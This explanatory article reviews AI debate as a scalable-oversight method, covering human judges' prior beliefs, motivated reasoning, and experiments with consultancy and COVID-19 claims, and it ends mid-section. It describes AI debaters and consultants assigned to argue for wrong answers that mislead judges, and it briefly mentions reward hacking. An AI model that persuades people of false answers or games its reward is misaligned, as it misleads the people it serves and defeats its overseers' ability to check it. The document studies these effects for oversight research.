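# AI debate on contested and value-laden questions judged by humans

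## What is AI debate, and which questions are contested?

In AI debate, two AI systems, the debaters, argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge, who can be a person or another AI system, picks the winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed the procedure in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way to train AI systems on tasks that people cannot check unaided. Scalable oversight is the wider problem of finding ways for people to supervise AI systems on such tasks.

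Most research on AI debate focuses on questions that have a right answer, even if it is hard to find. But people also want help with questions they disagree about, such as whether a policy works, whether to adopt it, or what they owe to strangers. The judge usually already has an opinion on these questions, and no one has a verified answer to some of them.

### The procedure

Irving and colleagues set the game out in five steps:

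1. Both debaters receive a question.
2. Each debater states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and decides who won.
5. The game is zero-sum: one debater's gain is the other's loss, so each tries to maximise its own chance of winning.

The judge follows an instruction in ordinary language, for example to pick whichever debater "said the most useful true thing". Training depends mostly on the fifth step. Nobody yet knows the right answer, so the verdict is the only reward. The hope is that a debater will avoid false claims if its opponent is rewarded for exposing them. After training, a user can stop at step 2 and take the answer.

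Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with the question of where to go on holiday. One debater, Alice, says Alaska, and the other, Bob, says Bali. Bob is ahead because Bali sounds warmer, until Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If Alice has no answer, Bob wins. The judge needs no prior knowledge of passport offices, and the debate skips nearly everything else relevant to the choice, such as beaches, the season and other destinations like Hawaii. Each debater picks the line of argument it expects to be strongest, so one short exchange between good debaters is evidence about how the other possible exchanges would have gone. Irving and colleagues compare this with the board game Go, where an amateur who doesn't know the best move can still watch two masters play the position out and count the score.

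In this original version, both debaters choose what to defend and may defend the same answer, so neither has to lie. In most experiments, researchers instead assign one debater the right answer and the other a wrong one, which lets them count how often the judge picks the right one. This also makes the debate more like a trial, since one debater must argue for the wrong answer regardless of which answer it would choose.

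### Why people proposed it, and what it assumes

Developers commonly train AI assistants by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people score or compare a model's outputs and training pushes the model towards what they preferred. This works as long as people can tell good output from bad. Irving and colleagues describe tasks at increasing levels of difficulty. At the easiest level, a person can demonstrate the task, such as labelling an image. At a harder level, the person can't do the task but can recognise success, such as a simulated robot doing a backflip. Harder still are tasks where a person can't tell whether the finished work is any good, such as a proof thousands of pages long. A second AI system could point out flaws in the work, but the person may be unable to judge those criticisms, or the criticisms of those criticisms. Debate turns this exchange of criticisms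 into a game that continues until the disagreement is small enough for the judge to decide.

A result from complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, shows which questions such a game could settle in principle. In this result, the person is replaced by H, a fast but limited algorithm that outputs true or false. On its own, H can settle only those questions q that it can compute directly, H(q). If one debater may supply a supporting statement x, H can settle any question for which some x makes H(q, x) true. These questions form the class NP, problems whose solutions are easy to check even when they are hard to find. With an opponent, the first debater wins if some statement x survives every possible reply y, written ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), and each further turn adds another "there is" (∃) or "for every" (∀). If the number of turns may grow polynomially with the length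 of the question, perfect play settles every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with polynomially growing memory.

Counting the primes below a very large number shows how this works. Alice states the total for the whole range and for its lower half. If the total is false, the count for at least one half is false too, and Bob says which. Alice splits that half, Bob picks again, and they continue until one number is left. Alice would lose if her total were false, even though the judge only does some addition and checks whether that one number is prime.

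In the theorem, however, H never makes mistakes within its limits. Irving and colleagues (2018) offer the theorem only as an analogy and list error-free judges among its simplifications. With real people as judges, the proposal also depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". This assumption, here called the truth advantage, is that the true answer is easier to defend when the debaters are equally able. Irving and colleagues treat whether it holds in a given setting as an empirical question.

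There was little evidence at the time. In the one formal experiment, two programs saw an image of a handwritten digit and took turns revealing single pixels to a judge, which was itself an image classifier. Given six random pixels, the classifier named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When an honest and a dishonest program took turns choosing the six pixels, the honest one won on 88.9% of images. That is a large gain, but the programs could not lie about a pixel, and the experiment did not test a judge who had feelings about the answer.

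A human judge might do better than that classifier or much worse. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Irving and Askell describe debate as an amplifier. A biased judge who gives up the bias once a debater points it out will give less biased verdicts. If the judge instead likes to hear the bias confirmed, they will pick whichever debater confirms it, and training on those verdicts will produce more arguments that do so. Irving and Askell suspect that debate helps when judges are above some threshold of ability and does harm when they are below it, but they call this an intuition and do not claim to know which side people fall on.

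### Facts, policies and values

Speed cameras illustrate three kinds of contested question. The first is about a disputed fact, such as whether the cameras on a particular road reduced crashes there. People contest this, sometimes angrily, but evidence such as crash records can in principle settle it. The second is about policy, such as whether the town should install more cameras. The answer depends on the crash figures but also on money, fairness and how residents feel about fines. The third is about values, such as how much surveillance of ordinary drivers is justified to save a given number of lives. Two people could agree on every figure and still answer it differently, because they disagree about what matters and how much.

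These kinds of question overlap. Even the holiday debate was a small policy question that involved both a fact (how long a passport takes) and a value (how much the traveller cares about warmth). In Irving and Askell's retelling, one debater argues that the traveller would rather be too hot than too cold, and the judge is the best authority on that point. No one has the same authority over what a town prefers, because its residents want different things. Irving and Askell also warn that people's values are too entangled with facts for anyone building a machine-learning model to separate them cleanly. One response is to break a dispute into parts and judge each separately.

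The truth advantage makes most sense for disputed facts, where one side has better evidence and the other has to work around it. On a value question, it is unclear which debater would have the advantage, or what "refuting a lie" would mean if neither debater has said anything false.

A question can also be difficult without being contested. Questions about the plot of an obscure science-fiction story can be very hard for someone who hasn't read it, but hardly anyone has a prior opinion about the answers. Several of the best-known debate experiments use questions of this kind.

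### Testing debate with an answer key

Debate is meant for questions that have no other source of truth, since engineers could train directly on one if it existed. But without a source of truth, experimenters cannot tell whether the judge chose well. Irving and Askell therefore recommend starting with questions whose answer the experimenters know and the judge does not. The wrong answer has to be plausible, and the debaters have to know more than the judge. The complete case for the truth should be too long to fit into the debate, since otherwise the honest debater could just write it out. The judge must also be able to check something, which rules out questions like the result of a coin toss that only the debaters saw.

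Questions with an answer key let researchers measure how often judges' verdicts match the key. The results can show whether people follow the better evidence when a capable opponent tries to steer them away from it, which also matters for policy questions because they involve facts. But no key exists for weighing privacy against safety, so these results can't show whether a debate helps anyone do that. They are probably also distorted in a subtler way, because the evidence already favors one side when a claim has a key, and it may not in a live controversy.

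Experimenters can sometimes partly check judges' decisions even when nobody knows the right answer. Irving and Askell suggest adapting a field experiment in which Bertrand and Mullainathan sent around 5,000 résumés to employers, randomly giving the applicants White-sounding or African American-sounding names, and found that the name changed the chance of a response. In the adapted version, debaters would argue over whether to call an applicant back. Nobody knows the right decision for a given résumé, but most people would agree that the name should not affect it, so an experimenter could measure whether debate reduces the name's effect on judges' decisions. This would test judges against one widely shared moral principle, so it would not help where the principle is itself in dispute.

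In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael rejects the argument that if debate makes an AI system truthful, people can just ask it what the right thing to do is. He argues that debaters have to know what a person values to tell which considerations are worth raising, and people value different things, so no single debater will serve everyone. He thinks a trainer can write down reasonable norms of evidence that apply to all judges for questions of truth, but he sees no equivalent for what people want. He considers the biggest difficulty to be that people are often wrong about what they want, or want something because somebody manipulated them, and there is no ideal version of a person available to give the feedback instead.

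In early work on AI debate, Irving and colleagues played an informal game in which two people argued over whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog, and they found lying extremely difficult. They conceded that a reader could accept this result and still doubt that debate works on complex moral questions, where the judge may have to give up a mistaken moral sentiment. For future work, they proposed experiments on moral questions with biased human judges, and suggested fairness and bias as subjects. They thought researchers could begin at once, without waiting for AI systems able to hold a conversation.

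### Consultancy, and the experiments with hidden texts

When a judge picks the right answer after 75% of debates, the debate itself may have helped, or the judge may just have benefited from talking with someone well informed. To separate these effects, *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced a comparison procedure called consultancy. A single AI system or human expert argues for one answer, which is wrong half the time, and the judge may ask questions before deciding. Guessing would score 50% in both procedures, so a difference in judges' accuracy reflects what the opponent adds.

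Consultancy also represents the worst case of ordinary training on human feedback. If the people giving feedback cannot tell a true answer from one that only sounds true, training will reward answers that sound true. A consultant who argues for a wrong answer deliberately reproduces that failure. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* that consultancy may be too easy to beat, because consultants are assigned the wrong answer half the time and a real assistant is not. A harder test is whether judges do better with debate than they would by answering alone.

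Michael and colleagues gave debaters a science-fiction story that the judge could not read, apart from short verified quotations. With experienced human debaters, human judges answered questions about the story correctly 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancies. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate lost its advantage, with judges correct 78% of the time after debates and 80% after consultancies. This was partly because GPT-4 was poor at defending wrong answers, which made it less able to mislead judges as a consultant. Kenton and colleagues then tested nine kinds of task with AI judges, most of them weaker than the debaters. Debate beat consultancy throughout. Compared with the AI judges answering unaided, debate clearly helped when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, except with the weakest judge. It helped little or not at all on other tasks, including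 mathematics and logic. On the text tasks, giving the AI judge the article worked better than any debate about it.

In these experiments, debate mainly gave judges information they lacked. The experiments provide little evidence about contested questions. In 91% of the debates that Michael and colleagues ran, the judge began between 45% and 55% confident in either answer. The researchers say they did not test strong prior views and that results might differ for political or ethical questions.

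Work since then has moved in two directions, one of which is training. In the 2023 and 2024 experiments with AI debaters, researchers only prompted existing models to argue, whereas the original proposal was to train them on the verdicts. Khan and colleagues (2024) made AI debaters more persuasive and found that judges became more accurate. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) adds a debate-like turn of criticism, without assigned sides, to the training itself. This reduced reward hacking, in which a model learns to earn high marks without doing the task well. The feedback came from AI, so the result bears on human verdicts only indirectly.

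The other direction matters more for contested questions because it brings in people who already hold a view. Rahman and colleagues (2025) tested judges with strong beliefs about disputed facts. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used no hidden text and had a strong AI model debate claims about ten scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft. About half the judges started with a false general belief about the subject. People chose the correct claim 41.3% of the time before reading a debate and 57.6% afterwards, while accuracy changed little with consultancy (51.3% before, 48.8% after). Human judges can therefore gain from debate without a secret document, which the results with AI judges had given little reason to expect. But the gain is modest, since 57.6% is not far above guessing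 and the debate group, which started ten points below the consultancy group, had more room to improve. The study also tested only claims with known answers.

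## How do a judge's beliefs and motives shape the verdict?

Judges who hold an opinion before a debate, as many did in the experiment by Carro and colleagues, have to combine it with the arguments they read. Bayes' rule, the rule in probability theory for revising a belief given new evidence, gives the weight each deserves. It also helps distinguish a judge who weighed the debate fairly and still voted wrongly from one who voted wrongly because the evidence was unwelcome.

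### What a fair judge does with a prior belief

The rule is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A judge who thinks a claim 20% likely has odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. After the debate:

new odds = old odds × P(debate | claim true) / P(debate | claim false)

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio, or factor for short. It equals 3 if the judge would be three times as likely to read these arguments if the claim were true as if it were false.

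Suppose the claim is that speed cameras reduced crashes on a certain road, that this is true, and that the debate favours it by a factor of 3. Three judges with different prior beliefs read the same debate:

| Belief before | Odds before | Odds after | Belief after | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.25 | 0.75 | 43% | wrong |
| 50% | 1 | 3 | 75% | right |
| 80% | 4 | 12 | 92% | right |

All three judges give the debate the same weight. The sceptic moves 23 percentage points toward the truth, almost twice as far as the believer, but still votes for the wrong debater because they end at 43%, which is less than half. At this factor, every judge who starts below 25% will also vote for the wrong debater.

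This is a problem for training because if most judges start below 25%, the majority will reward the debater who defended the false claim. Recruiting more judges with the same opinions won't help, because the error is systematic. More evidence would help, since a second debate with fresh evidence of equal strength would take the sceptic from 43% to 69%.

The sceptic may have a good reason for their prior belief, such as having read about other towns where cameras made no difference. Suppose the claim were false and a misleading debate favoured it by the same factor of 3. The undecided judge would end up 75% confident in the claim and vote wrongly, while the sceptic would end up 43% confident and vote correctly. A prior belief against a claim reduces the effect of misleading debates in its favour as much as that of sound ones, so whether the belief helps depends on how well founded it was.

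### When the judge discounts unwelcome evidence

If the sceptic also dislikes speed cameras and gives the debate a factor of 1.7 instead of 3, the odds become 0.25 × 1.7 = 0.425, and the sceptic's belief ends at about 30% instead of 43%.

This can happen even when each step seems reasonable. Suppose the honest debater's crash figures deserve a factor of 6, and the opponent's reply that traffic was already falling deserves a factor of one half, for a combined factor of 3. A judge who hunts for flaws in the crash figures might give them only 3.4 and accept the reply at face value, for a combined factor of 1.7. Each objection to the figures may be sensible, but the judge is wrong to raise objections against only one side.

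Motivated reasoning is weighing evidence by whether its conclusion is welcome instead of by its strength. In the formula, a prior belief is part of the old odds, while a motive distorts the factor. The sceptic's prior belief lowers the result from 75% to 43%, and the motive lowers it further to 30%. The verdict is the same either way, so an experimenter who records only verdicts cannot tell whether it came from prior belief or motive.

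Two fair debates are enough to change the fair sceptic's mind, but the motivated sceptic needs three. To reach the right verdict after one debate, the motivated judge must also start higher, at 37% instead of 25%.

Judges can get the factor wrong for reasons unrelated to motive, for example because one debater is more fluent or speaks last. Outside an invented example, experimenters can't know the right factor, and this has led to a long dispute about the psychological evidence.

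### The death-penalty experiment and its replications

The experiment that most people cite for biased judgement is one that Lord, Ross and Lepper published in 1979. Guess and Coppock (2018), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, repeated it, and they give both sets of results in the online appendix to *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*

Lord and colleagues surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates and invited back 48 who had firm views on the death penalty, 24 for it and 24 against. Each student read about two invented studies, one concluding that the death penalty deters murder and the other that it does not. One study compared murder rates over time and the other across neighbouring states, and Lord's team varied which method went with which conclusion. The students first saw only a study's result. They then read about its methods, criticisms of it and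 replies to them, and rated how well the study was conducted on a scale from −8 to 8.

Supporters of the death penalty rated the quality of the study that found deterrence at 1.5 on average and the study that found none at −1.6. Opponents rated them at −2.1 and −0.3. Ratings of how convincing the studies were followed the same pattern. Lord and colleagues called this biased assimilation, in which people find fault with evidence against their view but accept supporting evidence that is no stronger.

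The students also reported how their views had changed. Supporters said they had moved 1.5 points further in favour of the death penalty, and opponents said they had moved 1.7 points further against it. By these reports, balanced evidence had driven the two groups apart, an effect called attitude polarisation.

When the students had seen only the bare results, both groups reported moving in the direction of each study. Their views diverged after they read the details, criticisms and replies, which should worry anyone designing a debate because debates consist of such material. This pattern did not clearly reappear when Guess and Coppock repeated the procedure online in 2014 with 118 people. In their study, participants who opposed the death penalty already reported moving slightly further against it after seeing only a result in its favour.

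The rest of the original pattern did reappear, 35 years later and with different people. The biased ratings of evidence replicated closely. Supporters rated the study that found deterrence 3.2 points better than its rival, and opponents rated it 2.8 points worse. Both groups again said their views had hardened, on some measures by two to three times as much as the students had reported.

Polarisation has much weaker support. The original finding depends on people's own reports of how their attitudes changed, and people may report this poorly or use the question to say which side they are on. Several later teams instead asked people for their attitudes before and after the reading, and according to Guess and Coppock none of them found polarisation. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, add that two different changes had both been called polarisation. Some people move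 from a moderate view to an extreme one, which Kuhn and Lao count as genuine polarisation and found to be infrequent. Others move from a neutral view to a moderate one, which may only mean that they have worked out what they think.

The original experiment also had no control group. All 48 students read the same mixed evidence, so nobody could tell what their views would have been if they had read something else or nothing.

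### Do people move away from the evidence?

Guess and Coppock made the missing comparison in three experiments that randomly assigned what each person read. They were looking for backlash, a change of view in the opposite direction to the evidence. In the formula, a sceptic who discounts evidence has a factor between 1 and 3, and one who backlashes has a factor below 1.

The first experiment, on gun control, took place in June 2016, within weeks of the mass shooting in Orlando, with a nationally representative sample of 2,122 Americans. Some people saw graphs from an invented article that linked strict gun laws to fewer shootings, others saw graphs that linked strict laws to more, and a control group saw neither. Afterwards, 72% of those who saw the favourable graphs supported stricter laws, compared with 62% of those who saw the unfavourable ones and 69% of the control group. Neither supporters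 nor opponents of stricter laws shifted their views in the opposite direction to the graphs they saw.

In the second experiment, 1,169 people watched videos about the minimum wage. According to the corrected figures in *Errata On Guess and Coppock (2020)*, videos in favour of a raise increased support by 0.86 points on a seven-point scale among people who had opposed it, and by 0.29 points among people who already supported it. Supporters started above 6, so they had little room to rise. Still, the increase among opponents is the opposite of what one would expect if they had resisted the videos' arguments. Videos against a raise lowered support among supporters and had almost no effect on opponents.

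In the third experiment, again on the death penalty, 686 people read two studies in favour of it, two against it, or some other combination. Guess and Coppock estimated that reading two favourable studies rather than two unfavourable ones raised support by 0.68 points on a seven-point scale among supporters and by 0.23 points among opponents. Both effects are small, but both are in the direction of the evidence.

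The same experiment is a rare one that measured both belief in a disputed fact and support for the policy that depends on it. Among the roughly 500 people who did not start with extreme views, each study that found deterrence raised belief in deterrence by 0.25 points, and each study that found none lowered it by 0.24. The same studies shifted support for the death penalty by only 0.06 and 0.13 points, respectively. This difference need not reflect bias, because a person can accept that executions deter nobody and still think that murderers deserve them. A judge of a policy debate could therefore weigh the facts perfectly and still vote as before.

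Larger studies of factual corrections also find that backlash is unusual. An earlier experiment by Nyhan and Reifler had suggested that conservatives became more convinced that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction after reading that nobody had found any. In *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, Wood and Porter tested corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,100 people. They chose polarised issues where backlash would be expected, but no correction caused it. However, Guess and Coppock cite two experiments in which correcting a false belief about vaccines made people who were wary of vaccination less willing to get vaccinated.

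These results are good news for debate, but Guess and Coppock measured averages within groups, so they could have missed a few individuals who moved the wrong way. More importantly, movement toward the evidence does not show that people gave it enough weight. The motivated sceptic in the speed-camera example also moves in the right direction, from 20% to 30%. Ruling out backlash shows that the factor is above 1 on average, but not whether it should have been 3.

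### Bias, or a different starting point?

Tappin, Pennycook and Rand argue that many experiments of this kind cannot distinguish motivated reasoning from honest reasoning by people with different prior beliefs. This is because a surprising result is a reason to doubt its source. For example, someone whose bathroom scale shows a loss of twenty kilograms overnight should suspect that the scale is wrong.

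Suppose a study is equally likely to be sound or worthless. A sound study always gives the right answer, and a worthless one is right half the time. The study reports that the cameras worked. The chance of that report is 75% if they did work and 25% if they did not, so it should triple each judge's odds that they worked. The judge who started at 20% should now think it 29% likely that the study is sound, and the judge who started at 80% should think it 62% likely. Their opinions of the study's quality differ widely, in line with their prior beliefs, even though neither has any motive and both revised their odds on the cameras by the same factor.

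Biased ratings of evidence, the finding that replicates best, are therefore weak evidence of motivated reasoning. Guess and Coppock add that if people differ in how likely they think a piece of evidence would be under each hypothesis, Bayes' rule allows almost any pattern of response, including polarisation. Because the rule allows so much, a response that fits it isn't necessarily reasonable.

Studies of how people handle arguments come closer to showing that motives affect judgment. Edwards and Smith (1996) found that people spend longer on arguments that conflict with their beliefs, try harder to refute them, and then judge them to be weaker. *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs* (Taber and Lodge, 2006) reports two experiments on affirmative action and gun control. Participants rated arguments for their own side as stronger, argued against opposing arguments, and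 accepted supporting ones uncritically. When free to choose whose arguments to read, they looked for sources likely to agree with them. Taber and Lodge also reported that attitudes became more extreme, which is hard to reconcile with the later results from Guess and Coppock.

Scrutinizing a surprising argument more closely is partly defensible, just as it makes sense to check a bathroom scale that gives an unexpected reading. Choosing to read only one's own side is harder to defend, because it does little to help a person find out whether they are wrong. AI debate removes that choice by presenting the judge with both cases, but it cannot stop the judge from silently arguing with one debater and accepting what the other says without question. A debater can point out that a judge's objection is weak only if the judge voices it.

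To isolate the effect of motive, an experiment would need judges who have the same prior belief and the same trust in the source but differ in whether they want the claim to be true or false. This is hard to arrange for political claims, because people who want such a claim to be true usually believe it already. Most debate experiments do not attempt it. For example, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman et al., 2025) compared judges whose beliefs about COVID-19 differed, so both their priors and their motives may have differed.

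Whether a wrong verdict comes from a mistaken prior belief or from a motive matters less for training than for psychology, because it rewards the wrong debater either way. The cause matters much more when choosing a remedy. A fair judge with a mistaken prior belief needs more evidence, but a motivated judge will discount that evidence too, so it might be better to replace them or show them the evidence before they learn which conclusion it supports.

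### Ideology and the winners of online debates

Outside the laboratory, readers' prior beliefs strongly predict who they think won a debate. Durmus and Cardie (2019), in *Exploring the Role of Prior Beliefs for Argument Persuasion*, collected 67,315 debates between people on debate.org and nearly 200,000 votes. Voters on the site award points for conduct, spelling and grammar, reliable sources and convincing arguments, with arguments worth the most. Many users state their political ideology and religion on their profiles.

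Durmus and Cardie looked at debates about politics between a conservative and a liberal, where the voter was also one or the other, and tried to predict which side the voter would give more points to. Always guessing the side that won more often was right 50.9% of the time. Predicting from features of the language, such as politeness, rhetorical questions and signs of evidence, raised accuracy to 59.6%. Predicting from the match between the voter's ideology and the debaters' alone raised it to 80.4%, and adding the language features increased that only to 81.8%.

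The comparison somewhat disadvantages language-based prediction. A predictor that sees only the text must make the same guess for every voter in a debate, and because voters disagreed, no such predictor could have exceeded 75.4% accuracy. The language features were also crude. They captured whether a debater had cited a source, but not whether the source supported the argument. So the gap between 59.6% and 80.4% does not measure how much good arguments matter to voters.

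The results for religion were different. Durmus and Cardie looked only at voters who had changed their stance during the debate and asked which debater had convinced them. Shared religious ideology and language each predicted this 65.4% of the time. These voters had shown at least some openness to argument by changing their minds, so comparing the two analyses doesn't establish that people judge religion more fairly than politics.

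Voters on debate.org could also see the debaters' profiles, so they may have voted for a fellow conservative or liberal as much as for an argument. An AI debater with an assigned side has no such profile, although a judge may still react to the position it defends. Most of these debates also have no checkable answer. If a liberal and a conservative pick different winners in a debate about welfare, one of them may have misjudged the facts, or they may value different things. The 75.4% ceiling still shows how much the result of a political debate depends on who happens to vote, because even the best possible guess about a debate's winner would have been wrong for about one voter in four.

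### What judges believe about the AI

A judge can be neutral about the subject of a debate and still hold a strong belief about the system that is arguing. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Confirmation bias*, using questions few people have feelings about: contract law, the law of evidence, surgery, and translation into Lojban, an artificial language. The AI's answers were right 75% of the time, and the researchers told every participant that it was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time".

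If an adviser is right three times out of four on questions with two possible answers, a judge should multiply the odds that its answer is correct by 3, which takes a judge with no other information from 50% to 75%. Some reliance on the AI is therefore reasonable, but people may rely on it too much because of automation bias, the tendency to assume that a machine's answer is right and neglect evidence against it, or confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that fits what one already believes.

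In the first experiment, 192 people each answered four questions, talked to GPT-3.5 about them, and answered again. The average probability they gave to the AI's preferred answer rose from 53% to 81%. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but they would have scored 75% by copying the AI every time.

The first of the two simple interventions resembled a very short debate. Before the conversation, half the participants read an argument for each answer, both written by the AI. They scored 73%, compared with 69% for those who saw no arguments, but Recchia and colleagues found no significant overall benefit. The arguments did make people less deferential. In the formula's terms, participants who saw no arguments moved toward the AI's answer by an average factor of about 5, compared with about 2.9 for those who saw both. People who had seen both arguments were more accurate on questions where the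 AI was wrong, without a matching loss where it was right.

That is the most encouraging result here for debate, but it came from an analysis the researchers had not planned in advance. Participants who saw both arguments also had slightly worse Brier scores, a measure that penalises confidence in wrong answers and doubt about right ones. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to the AI being right most of the time, so that people who trusted it more were usually confident in a correct answer. The same trust in a less reliable AI would have worsened their scores.

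The second intervention gave people help with checking. In the main experiment, 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom worked through 48 questions over several weeks. For each question they stated their confidence, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, stated their confidence again, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes without using other AI systems. Half also received a list of six points to investigate, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

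The lists did not help. People who received them were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for those who did not. The lists seem to have done slight harm in the first wave of participants and made no difference in the second, where participants had clearer instructions and a $15 bonus for each correct answer. Experts who reviewed the questions GPT-4 had got wrong thought only 39% of its suggested points were likely to lead a non-expert toward the right answer. A separate group of ten people who did the research without seeing any AI answer also scored 73%. Two of them did better than all 106 participants in the main experiment, though the group is too small for this to prove much.

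More troublingly, participants in both groups became more confident in the AI's answer after looking for evidence about it, even when the answer was wrong. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, but the bonus for correct answers did not stop it from rising. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), the shorter conference version of the study, includes participants' own explanations of their reasoning. They commonly said that they had found nothing that contradicted the AI and took this as a sign that it was right. One participant who could not settle a legal question sided with the AI because "more often than not, AI is correct".

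Recchia and colleagues interpret this as confirmation bias, but the objection about different starting points applies here too. Someone who searches properly for an error and finds none should become more confident in the answer, even though they will sometimes be wrong. If the participants made a mistake, it was to overestimate how well 20 minutes of searching in an unfamiliar field tested the answer. The experiment cannot settle whether confirmation bias was responsible, because every participant received the same description of the AI. To isolate the effect of beliefs about the AI's reliability, researchers would have to tell some people that the system was usually right and others that it was often wrong, and show both groups the same answers.

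This was probably not motivated reasoning. Nobody in the experiment had reason to prefer one meaning of a Lojban sentence over another, and many had a financial incentive to get it right. Misplaced trust can lead judges to the wrong answer even when politics and pride play no part, and on contested questions it may add to the effects of both.

Trust in the AI may also have inflated earlier results. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues reported that people working with a language model did better than either the people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations and found that, on questions of factual knowledge, those that ended in a right answer were shorter, averaging 4.5 messages from the person rather than 5.6. They suspect that people gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the model's. Harder questions could also explain the longer conversations,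 so the evidence is only suggestive. If Recchia and colleagues are right, the advantage came from combining what the person and the model knew, and it will disappear once the AI knows everything the person does.

Recchia and colleagues did not test a debate with several turns, and they say their results may not apply to stronger procedures. But a judge who already knew, or could guess, which answer the AI system prefers would not start the debate neutral. In the first experiment, average confidence in the AI's answer was 81%. A judge with that much confidence in a wrong answer would give the correct one a 19% chance, and a debate that tripled the odds of the correct answer would raise that only to 41%.

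## Does debate help people with strong beliefs judge disputed facts?

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman and colleagues selected judges by their existing beliefs. Half accepted the scientific consensus on COVID-19 and half were sceptical of it. Both groups judged whether specific claims about the disease were true, sometimes after a debate between two AI systems and sometimes after a consultancy with one.

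Debate raised accuracy by about seven percentage points in each group. Its advantage over consultancy is larger and better known, but it arose mostly because a single AI arguing for a wrong answer talked many people out of a right one. This happened much less often when a second AI was there to object.

### The claims, the judges and the two procedures

The claims came from CheckCOVID, a collection of statements that experts had labelled true or false by checking them against journal articles. Rahman and colleagues used GPT-4o to screen the claims against six criteria for good debate questions, several of which follow Irving and Askell's advice. For example, a claim's wording could not give away the answer, and the answer could not depend heavily on the date. A further selection by hand left 121 claims.

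One claim is that homemade cloth masks block fewer aerosols than surgical masks. Someone who is sure that masks work could easily get this wrong, and someone who doubts masks could get it right for a bad reason. A judge's general view of the pandemic therefore doesn't determine how they will assess a particular claim.

Rahman and colleagues surveyed 650 people on Prolific, a website for recruiting research participants, and kept 68 of them, all in the United States. Of these, 34 held mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and 34 held sceptical ones.

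Each session began with the judge calling a claim true or false and rating their confidence from 0 to 100. In a debate, one copy of GPT-4o then argued that the claim was true and another that it was false, both citing reference sources the researchers had supplied. In each of the three rounds, the judge could question either debater, ask for clarification or point out a problem. In a consultancy, one copy of GPT-4o used the same kind of sources to argue for a single answer over three rounds, and it had a 50% chance of being assigned the wrong answer. At the end, the judge gave a verdict, a new confidence rating and written reasons. A session took about 11 minutes.

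After removing poor-quality work, Rahman and colleagues had 448 debates and 448 consultancies. Debate judges completed an average of 8.8 each and consultancy judges 6.6, so there were about 51 debate judges and 68 consultancy judges.

### Accuracy, and what the 15.2 points measure

Judges were right about 63.2% of claims before a debate and 70.1% after it. With consultancy, their accuracy went from 61.4% to 60.0%. Guessing would score about 50%, so judges began with some knowledge, and the debates added a moderate amount. The study's main result is the ten-point gap between the two final scores. Its p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large if the two procedures worked equally well, was below 0.01.

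The 15.2-point improvement highlighted in the abstract for judges with mainstream beliefs is the difference between their accuracy after debate (71.1%) and after consultancy (55.9%). Debate raised their accuracy by 6.9 points, from 64.2%, and consultancy lowered it by 7.5 points, from 63.4%, so about half of the difference comes from consultancy making judges less accurate.

The abstract's 4.7-point figure for sceptics is also a gap between debate and consultancy. Sceptics rose from 62.0% to 69.0% with debate and from 59.3% to 64.3% with consultancy, gains of 7.0 and 5.0 points. The 4.7-point gap between the final scores could well be chance (p = 0.2), and 2.7 points of it existed before any arguments were made, because sceptics' first answers happened to be better in the debate sessions.

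Debate therefore helped sceptical and mainstream judges almost equally, whereas consultancy harmed one group and apparently helped the other.

### Who changed their minds

An average gain of seven points could come from a few judges correcting themselves, or from many judges switching in both directions with slightly more of them ending up right. To tell these apart, Rahman and colleagues counted harmful changes, in which a judge who began with the right answer ended with the wrong one, and beneficial changes, which go the other way. Their percentages convert into these numbers of sessions:

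| Judges and procedure | Sessions | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream, debate | 232 | 36 | 20 |
| Mainstream, consultancy | 227 | 35 | 52 |
| Sceptical, debate | 216 | 38 | 23 |
| Sceptical, consultancy | 221 | 44 | 33 |

Mainstream judges corrected themselves equally often with debate and consultancy. They did better with debate only because they made fewer harmful changes, 20 compared with 52 with consultancy (last column). Sceptics showed a similar but weaker pattern, and they made slightly more beneficial changes with consultancy than with debate.

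With both groups combined, 45% of judges who began with a wrong answer corrected it after a debate, compared with 46% after a consultancy, in which a single AI argued for the wrong answer half the time. Among judges who began with a right answer, 15% abandoned it after a debate and 31% after a consultancy. Debate's advantage in this experiment was therefore that it misled fewer correct judges, although people often describe it as a way to correct mistaken ones.

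The evidence that debate improved the sceptics' verdicts at all is also weaker than the seven-point gain suggests. Sceptics changed their answer in 61 debates, 38 times for the better and 23 times for the worse. If each change had been equally likely to be for the better or for the worse, a split at least this uneven would still occur about 7% of the time.

### What a wrong consultant did to judges who had been right

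Judges' accuracy with consultancy averaged 60.0%, but it depended heavily on which answer the consultant argued for. Judges were right 84% of the time when it argued for the right answer and 37% of the time when it argued for the wrong one.

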